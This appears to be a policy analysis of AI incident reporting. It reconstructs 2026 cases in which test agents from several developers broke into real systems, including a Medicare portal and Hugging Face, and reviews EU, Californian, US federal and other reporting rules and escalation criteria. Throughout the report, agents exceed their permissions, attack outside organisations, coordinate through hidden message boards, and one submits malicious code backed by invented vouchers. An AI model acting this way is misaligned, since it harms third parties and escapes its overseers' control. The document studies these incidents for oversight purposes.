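An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the government heard nothing about it for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events, in Australian time, from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. A minister released them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

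OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI then waited 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

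OpenAI sent its email, which described a "security vulnerability", to an address for tip-offs from the public. It arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

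OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for bug reports, not to anything like the national focal points that receive outbreak warnings, and the agency handled it as a bug report. Sending it to a better address might have saved the government about a week. OpenAI could have saved four weeks by writing as soon as it recorded the breach, and almost eight by noticing the breach when it happened.

### What other developers found when they looked

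Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own records and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by 24 July it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during exercises run with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access, and neither company had realised it.

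Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July but had not yet reached one of them when it published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April. Two of the organisations had not detected the intrusions, as CyberScoop also reported. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records.

In August, while gathering files for a METR investigation, Anthropic found more transcripts from tests with internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January, that its own earlier search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It has agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is a broader arrangement than METR had at OpenAI.

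Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The models had repeatedly reasoned that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, concludes that the models leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on. Anthropic says its claims about what the models believed were too strong.

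Google's Gemini got into three real companies' systems during an exercise run by Irregular in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target had the same name as a real company, as in one of Anthropic's incidents. Irregular confirmed that the same security problems had led to incidents with other developers' models. It says it notified the relevant developers in late July and has since fixed the problems.

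Google confirmed the Gemini incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, says Google had not disclosed them earlier because it saw the episode as "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment. Google's reasoning was that the model stopped once it had identified the company as real. Anthropic first explained its own incidents in a similar way, but abandoned that explanation six weeks later. A rule requiring companies to disclose only misalignment might have let both stay silent in July.

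The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. They later found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet since 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

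AISI notified GitHub, the platform the agents had used, before publishing its findings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the publication date as 4 August. AISI noticed the problem faster than any of the developers noticed theirs, but only through general security monitoring. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

OpenAI has since begun to publish cases regularly. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process on 16 September, alongside six reports of behaviour from the previous six months. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) described these as the first reports under the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October, most from May or June. Competitors can learn from these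 cases, but many were months old when OpenAI published them.

### The delays compared

The table puts the main incidents in the order in which they happened.

| Incident | Happened | Developer or tester noticed | Those affected heard | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, outside test | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three other Claude incidents, Irregular's tests | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July for two organisations, later for the third | 30 July |
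| Gemini, Irregular's test | May | By late July | By 18 September | 18 September |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | After about 19 September |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July, but Hugging Face already knew of the intrusion | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before 4 August | 4 August |

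As with disease outbreaks, the longest delay usually came before anyone noticed the failure. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest April incident and then three days to contact the organisations affected. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days for detection, which AISI met and OpenAI exceeded by a day in the Hugging Face breach. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow both to notice the breach and to report it.

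Hugging Face was unusual in detecting the intrusion itself. Services Australia and at least two of the organisations that Claude reached had noticed nothing, so a developer that did not disclose those incidents could reasonably have expected nobody to find out. The table may understate the typical delay, because it omits incidents that are still undiscovered or that a company has found but not disclosed.

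### What a warning on 27 June could have changed

If OpenAI had warned its competitors on 27 June, whether or not any law required it to, it could have told them that agents in a cyber test were leaving one another messages in a shared service and using that service to reach other parts of the network. If the responders had also known what their colleagues saw in May, they could have added that agents had got onto the internet.

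A competitor with this information could have searched its own shared services for messages between agents and checked whether its offline tests were really offline. Checking the tests would probably have exposed the problem at Irregular, even though OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by a different route. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic needed three days to find its incidents and six to contact the organisations affected. At the same speed, it would have contacted them by 3 July instead of 27 July. Irregular could then have alerted Google and the other developers more than three weeks earlier.

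The search for messages would also have been worthwhile, since METR notes that agents from other companies have improvised message boards. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. This is some evidence that an unwanted tendency can appear in models from more than one developer. But Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents.

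The three-week estimate is optimistic, because Anthropic began its search after learning that OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company. A note on 27 June would have described odd behaviour inside a test that OpenAI's staff had decided not to stop, which would have given a competitor much less reason to suspend its cyber tests and review 141,000 runs. The competitors also had little to tell OpenAI in return, since Anthropic had not yet noticed any of its incidents.

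It is also doubtful that a duty to report would have produced such a note if, like the duty in the IHR, it depended on the reporter's own assessment. OpenAI's on-call staff assessed the activity on 27 June and did not think it serious enough to stop the run, so they probably would not have thought it serious enough to report. Such a duty might not have covered the Gemini incidents either, because Google decided that its model had "acted appropriately".

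A duty to report would have had a better chance of working on 5 July. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of an internal system, and it was sure enough of one flaw to report it to JFrog the next day. That report helped JFrog fix its software, but JFrog, as a software vendor, had no reason to warn other developers about the agents' behaviour. If OpenAI had also been required to report the behaviour within a day, it would have done so by 6 July, before the tests restarted and five days before the breach.

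A report might have helped OpenAI itself more than its competitors, who could not have protected Hugging Face in those five days. To write it, someone would have had to find out what the agents had been doing with the package service, and might have come across the observations from May and June. The leaders would then have known about the message board when OpenAI decided whether to restart the tests. This depends on how thorough the report had to be, since filling in a short form about which system had failed would not have led anyone to those observations.

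Hugging Face would not have received a warning meant only for frontier developers, because it is not one. OpenAI's records contained a separate reason to contact it. On 26 May, agents had created a repository on the site using login tokens that six Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But agents also relied on exposed user credentials in July, and a message in May might have prompted Hugging Face to look for them.

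### Whether publication would have been enough

The events of July make a good case for simply publishing. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, with no legal duty to report and no confidential channel between the companies. A public announcement also reaches organisations such as Hugging Face and Services Australia, which a network of developers might leave out.

But AISI's incident began four days after that announcement. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models became more capable. The news from OpenAI may not have seemed relevant to AISI, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from an environment that was supposed to be closed. A warning addressed to testing organisations could have explained what the escape meant for tests that allowed internet access by design.

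Publication also can't always come first. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare breach in August, other people could have tried the same method before Services Australia had secured the portal. A private warning can go out before the weakness is fixed. Irregular told developers about its faulty tests in late July, about seven weeks before the public heard about Gemini, and says it had fixed the known problems well before then.

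When warnings are private, however, outsiders cannot judge what happened, and the public might never have heard about Gemini if the *Wall Street Journal* had not asked. Some people distrust even voluntary publication. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power.

An early warning about the January incident could have prevented more than a warning about any other. The same company built the exercises involved in this incident and the later ones, and the cause was similar, in that the test was connected to the internet by mistake. If Anthropic had told its testing partner at the time, the partner could have checked its other exercises before Claude models began attacking real organisations in April and before Gemini did so in May. But Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, too late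 to give that warning.

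## What must AI developers report today, and to whom?

Developers of the most capable AI models must report certain incidents to the European Union and California, and from the start of 2027 they must also report to New York and Illinois. Most of the triggers in these laws require serious harm, and lawyers disagree about whether any of them covered the Hugging Face breach. None of the laws requires a developer to warn its competitors. Since October 2026, US federal officials have asked for much earlier reports, but no federal law clearly obliges a company to send them.

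### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties because it treats AI models and AI systems differently. A model is the trained component, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and a system is a product that uses a model, such as hiring software.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires the company behind such a model to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay" to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026.

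Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch (2026), in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared. The definition does not mention cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds companies or courts.

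The Code also defines "undue delay." Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the deadlines, which start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
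| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed this part of the Code. Meta declined, so it has to show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

A company that has signed the Code must meet the deadlines even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, and its initial report can note what it does not yet know. This partly avoids a gap in the IHR, which lets a government postpone its deadline by prolonging an assessment. But like the IHR, the Code sets no time limit for noticing a particular incident.

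The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must submit a final report that includes a root cause analysis. It must keep its records for at least five years. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

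Developers report near misses only as supporting evidence in reports on serious incidents. If the hospital agent tried to sign in to the prescription system and failed, its developer would not have to report the attempt. If the agent later got in and caused a serious breach, the final report should mention any connected pattern of earlier attempts. The AI Office would learn about these warning signs after the breach.

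The Code requires companies to look beyond their own logs by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell customers and other outsiders how to report an incident to them or to the authorities. WHO's experience with unofficial reports suggests that these outside sources could matter a good deal.

Reports under Article 55 are confidential, and the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the maximum fine for failing to report as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

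The second duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a job or that form part of a medical device. The provider must report a serious incident to a national market surveillance authority within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. If an organisation using the system spots a serious incident, it must tell the provider first and then the authorities. Article 73 will probably have little effect for some time, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk by their use, and 2 August 2028 for those in products covered by other EU safety laws.

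### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to the law's text on CounselStack, a legal database, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police, within 24 hours.

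Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

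The report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote does not apply to them.

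Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The law protects employees with safety responsibilities if they take serious concerns to the state's Attorney General. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office and the Attorney General can pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security.

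Competitors are not on that list. They may learn something from an annual summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the summary must combine and anonymise the incidents, and there are few frontier developers. If only two have filed reports, the Office may have to leave out almost every detail that would help a third know what to look for.

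Large developers must also summarize for the Office, usually every three months, any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. But LawAI points out that the duty covers only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a company can disclose less by doing fewer of them.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will shorten the deadline to 72 hours when they take effect at the start of 2027. Both use California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The shorter deadline will help with incidents that meet this definition, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that none of the known cases in which agents escaped their limits clearly meets it.

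### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Arnold and Llerena had already doubted in July that the law applied. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's deception trigger could have required a report.

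That trigger has three conditions. The first is that the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about this because the agents might simply have used every available means to finish their task. METR's later finding about the agents' motives makes deception easier to show. The second condition, that the test was not designed to bring out this deception, is probably also met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill.

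The third condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is much harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the law is meant to address. But others could reasonably see about 700 agents attacking an outside company as evidence of that risk. This trigger is a problem because the developer has to settle the question before filing a report, when the report is supposed to help the authorities answer it.

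Even if the law had applied, the state would have learned little new from OpenAI's report. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so the report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition that would include such losses of control.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but it is less clear that it had to. Herbosch finds that only one part of Article 3(49), serious harm to property, could plausibly apply, and "property" there seems to mean physical objects. On that narrow reading, OpenAI did not have to report, because the agents damaged nothing physical.

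The Commission's guidelines, however, treat a serious cybersecurity breach "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as a serious incident, and give the example of a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The model is the attacker in that example, so Herbosch argues that the guidelines can also cover a model that attacks someone else. The Code is clearer, because it applies whenever a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach. As a signatory, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report.

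The other difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes a closed test and reaches real systems. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the attack. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, only two days before the agents began breaking in.

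Herbosch thinks that Sol's part in the attack was enough to bring the whole incident within the Act, including what the unreleased model did. This is reasonable, since the definition covers harm that a model causes indirectly. But the duty to report may then have depended on a product launch, because the case for a report would have been much weaker if the unreleased model had carried out the same attack on Hugging Face alone.

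OpenAI probably owed a report under the Code it had signed, but a court might not find that the Act itself required one. Only the Commission enforces these rules, and it says it will follow its own interpretation of them, so a cautious company would report anyway.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a public registry of software packages that its agents had targeted in May (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers revealed the case. According to Herbosch, the agents uploaded hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations. It also did not report that its agents had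 turned a German-language website into a message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach. If the Code's five-day limit covered that incident, a report was due by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. But that report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, not to Australia. Arnold and Llerena explain that the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries that have a confidentiality agreement with it. The Commission does not have to share it, whereas WHO must warn other states.

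### The AI Office's questions

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the office made the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

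The Commission had not formally opened an investigation by early December, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as one. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

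People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is a separate duty under the Act, so the case may not be about late or missing reports. Even so, the requests show an advantage the EU has over California. LawAI notes that nothing in SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or a follow-up report, whereas the AI Office can question a company whose first account lacks detail.

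### What federal officials want

The US government moved towards incident reporting over about three weeks in autumn 2026. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to four layers of controls and audits. President Trump then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident that gave the task force its first occasion to act. During testing, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

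The task force responded in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta could still find no federal law that clearly required companies to report such escapes. The disclosure requirement is therefore a White House expectation, and a company that ignored it would risk the government's displeasure more than a fine.

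"Immediately" also doesn't specify when the reporting period begins. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay that the police complained about came before Anthropic noticed, so even a strict rule on prompt disclosure would have removed only the delay after that.

The most detailed federal document is a set of voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in mid-October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. An event that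 created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident counts as a control near miss.

These definitions fit the failures of 2026 much better than the state laws do. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service, which looks like a control incident even though no outsider had been harmed. What staff saw on 27 June was probably at least a near miss. The definition excludes events caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, so it would not cover most jailbreaks, which the task force's planned process is meant to include.

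Under the practices, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart a system. The practices also set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies, but a company can ignore all of this without penalty.

Voluntary federal guidance could, in principle, become enforceable in California. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules, as long as its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this route breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. However, the guidance would bind only developers that opted in, and few would volunteer for a broader duty unless they got something in return.

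Congress has considered a firmer rule, the FRONTIER Act. As *Congress moves at tech pace* described it in July, the bill would require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal. Three of the four conditions that trigger a report can be met without any harm occurring. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers, which would at least make clear who has to report.

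### Rules in other countries

Outside the United States and the EU, few laws require the company that trains a model to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. But reports made to the Chinese government do not reach American developers, and Chinese developers do not receive those made to the EU.

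In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Reporting usually used channels set up under older rules, such as those for banks or data protection, so the duty to report fell on organisations that use AI. Under such a rule, the hospital might have to report what the agent did, but the developer would not.

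South Korea comes closest to the EU. Its Framework Act imposes binding risk-assessment duties on developers, but it does not single out catastrophic dangers such as loss of control. Korea and India are among the seven jurisdictions where at least some rules call for reporting risk-assessment results to a named authority. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the survey call for such reporting. India's national AI testing guidelines are voluntary.

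At the end of July, Australia's main national AI policy was advisory and its AI Safety Institute had no enforcement powers, which helps to explain why the Medicare breach caught the government unprepared. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI models, only the EU had given that body the power to act on what it found.

### Comparison with the health rules

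Neither the European nor the Californian law requires reports of near misses or adds up related incidents that are each too small to count, according to an analysis by Gomez and colleagues that Schwab and colleagues cite. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June were a series of such incidents. The IHR handle these cases better, because a health ministry can use the decision instrument to assess several odd but minor findings together, or consult WHO if it still cannot decide.

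The takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which staff discovered on 5 July, is harder to judge under the EU's rules. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had not released Sol when it discovered the takeover. GovAI also notes that the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Even a timely report might therefore not have reached other developers.

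The table compares the two laws with the IHR. New York and Illinois use California's trigger, so its first row applies to them too.

| Feature | IHR | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trigger | Yes. A state can have to notify before it knows the cause. | Partly. Suspecting the model's involvement is enough, but a serious incident must have happened. | Rarely. Three of the four triggers require harm. |
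| Consultation under doubt | Yes. A state should consult WHO, in confidence, when it has too little information. | Partly. A company can send an incomplete first report. | No procedure. A developer can amend a report after filing it. |
| Outside sources | Yes. WHO can use press reports and information from other governments. | Yes. Companies must check public sources, and outsiders can report to the authorities. | Yes. The public and employees can report, but the state need not review the public's reports. |
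| Verification | WHO can ask, and the state has 24 hours to reply, but WHO cannot force it to. | The AI Office can demand information, investigate and fine. | SB 53 gives the Office no power to order an investigation or a follow-up report. |
| Onward warning | Yes. WHO must send other states what they need to respond to a risk. | No routine warning to other developers. The Commission can share some information with foreign regulators. | Reports can go to other parts of government. Developers get only an anonymised annual summary. |

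## What should trigger a report before anyone is harmed?

Staff can report a danger before it causes harm only if the trigger is something they can already see, such as an agent getting into a system it had no permission to use. Reports made only after injury or damage come too late to prevent the first case, but if staff must report every oddity, the receiving body may get so many reports that it overlooks the few that matter. The first published test of escalation criteria for AI used only ten incidents, so nobody yet knows how often a given trigger would lead to late or unnecessary reports.

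### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that frontier developers notice 10,000 anomalies a year and that 20 of them are early signs of a serious failure. A broad trigger picks up 95% of the serious cases and 10% of the harmless ones, while a narrow trigger picks up 50% and 0.5%.

| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases reported | 19 | 10 |
| Serious cases missed | 1 | 10 |
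| Harmless anomalies reported | 998 | 50 |
| Total reports | 1,017 | 60 |
| Share of reports that are serious | About 1 in 54 | 1 in 6 |

Almost every report under the broad trigger is a false alarm, even at a false-alarm rate of 10%, because there are 499 harmless anomalies for every serious one. If an analyst needs a day for each report and works 220 days a year, the broad trigger keeps between four and five analysts busy, while the narrow one takes a single analyst about three months. Nine more early warnings would be well worth four extra salaries.

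The broad trigger becomes unworkable if anomalies increase but serious cases do not. With a million anomalies, it would produce about 100,000 reports and require more than 450 analysts. Sidhu and colleagues expect developers to have the same problem with their own monitoring, because staff must check each alert and alerts increase as the systems grow.

Reporting only incidents that caused harm would discard most of the useful evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. The paper also gives an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. The proportions may be quite different for AI, but hospitals would learn very little if they studied only the cases in which a patient was badly hurt.

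The wording of the trigger matters as much as its breadth, because companies exploit vague rules. The same paper describes American carmakers that responded to unclear reporting requirements by denying that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled cars for the same faults the regulator had identified. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

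### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez and colleagues designed a flowchart that sorts AI incidents into three groups. Governments "escalate" an incident if it needs international coordination, issue an "alert" if other countries need information or help, and "discard" it if it needs no international response. The flowchart is meant for governments, but a developer deciding whether to warn others would have to answer many of the same questions. The researchers started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, favouring those that recur in the rules of several fields, such as health, finance and cybersecurity. An assessor works through them in order:

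1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does existing law exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer without permission, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
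5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on the severity scale)?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The third criterion adapts the IHR's short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that states must always report. A single case of a model helping with a weapon is enough for escalation, whether or not anyone uses the weapon. Gomez and colleagues argue that acting this early is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

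A laboratory can confirm smallpox with a test, but no test shows that a developer has lost control of a model. When OpenAI's responders looked at the ExploitGym run on 27 June, they could still have stopped it, so they would probably have said they were in control. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US Congress, has the same difficulty. It lists "Loss of control of such model" as an incident even if nobody is hurt (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026), but staff would still have to decide when control was lost. Arnold and Llerena suggest that loss of control should be enough to require a report, but that a law should not depend on it. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security.

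### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents. They also varied some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result changed.

| Incident | Result | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Met the third criterion immediately |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Many smaller harms, assessed together |
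| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Many smaller harms, assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Nobody had identified the model or its operator |
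| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have helped to detect the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and lasting damage |
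| A network of websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and lasting damage |

The flowchart worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part. The results for Grok and ChatGPT are less certain. Gomez and colleagues say that both cases passed the severity test once they had grouped the individual harms. They also say that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and that the scale has no way to combine categories. The assessors seem to have used their own judgement to reach a sensible answer that the written rules did not quite support.

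The ricin case suggests a problem with the order of the assessor's questions. Help with a biological or chemical weapon should lead to immediate escalation, but the assessor asks about it only after someone has confirmed that AI was involved. The IHR avoid this problem because they sometimes require a health ministry to notify WHO before it knows the cause. Even before AI involvement is confirmed, a developer told about the plot could at least check its records for the suspects' accounts.

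The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents that had already attracted attention, and the three they discarded failed on scope or causation. A trigger would also be applied to thousands of minor anomalies, and the exercise included none. The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, knowing how most of the cases had turned out. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently and recommend exercises with a wider group. The study that gave ten invented outbreaks to 142 national focal points would be a good model, because it compared the answers of people who would have to use the rules with those of independent experts.

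### Why existing rules miss incidents

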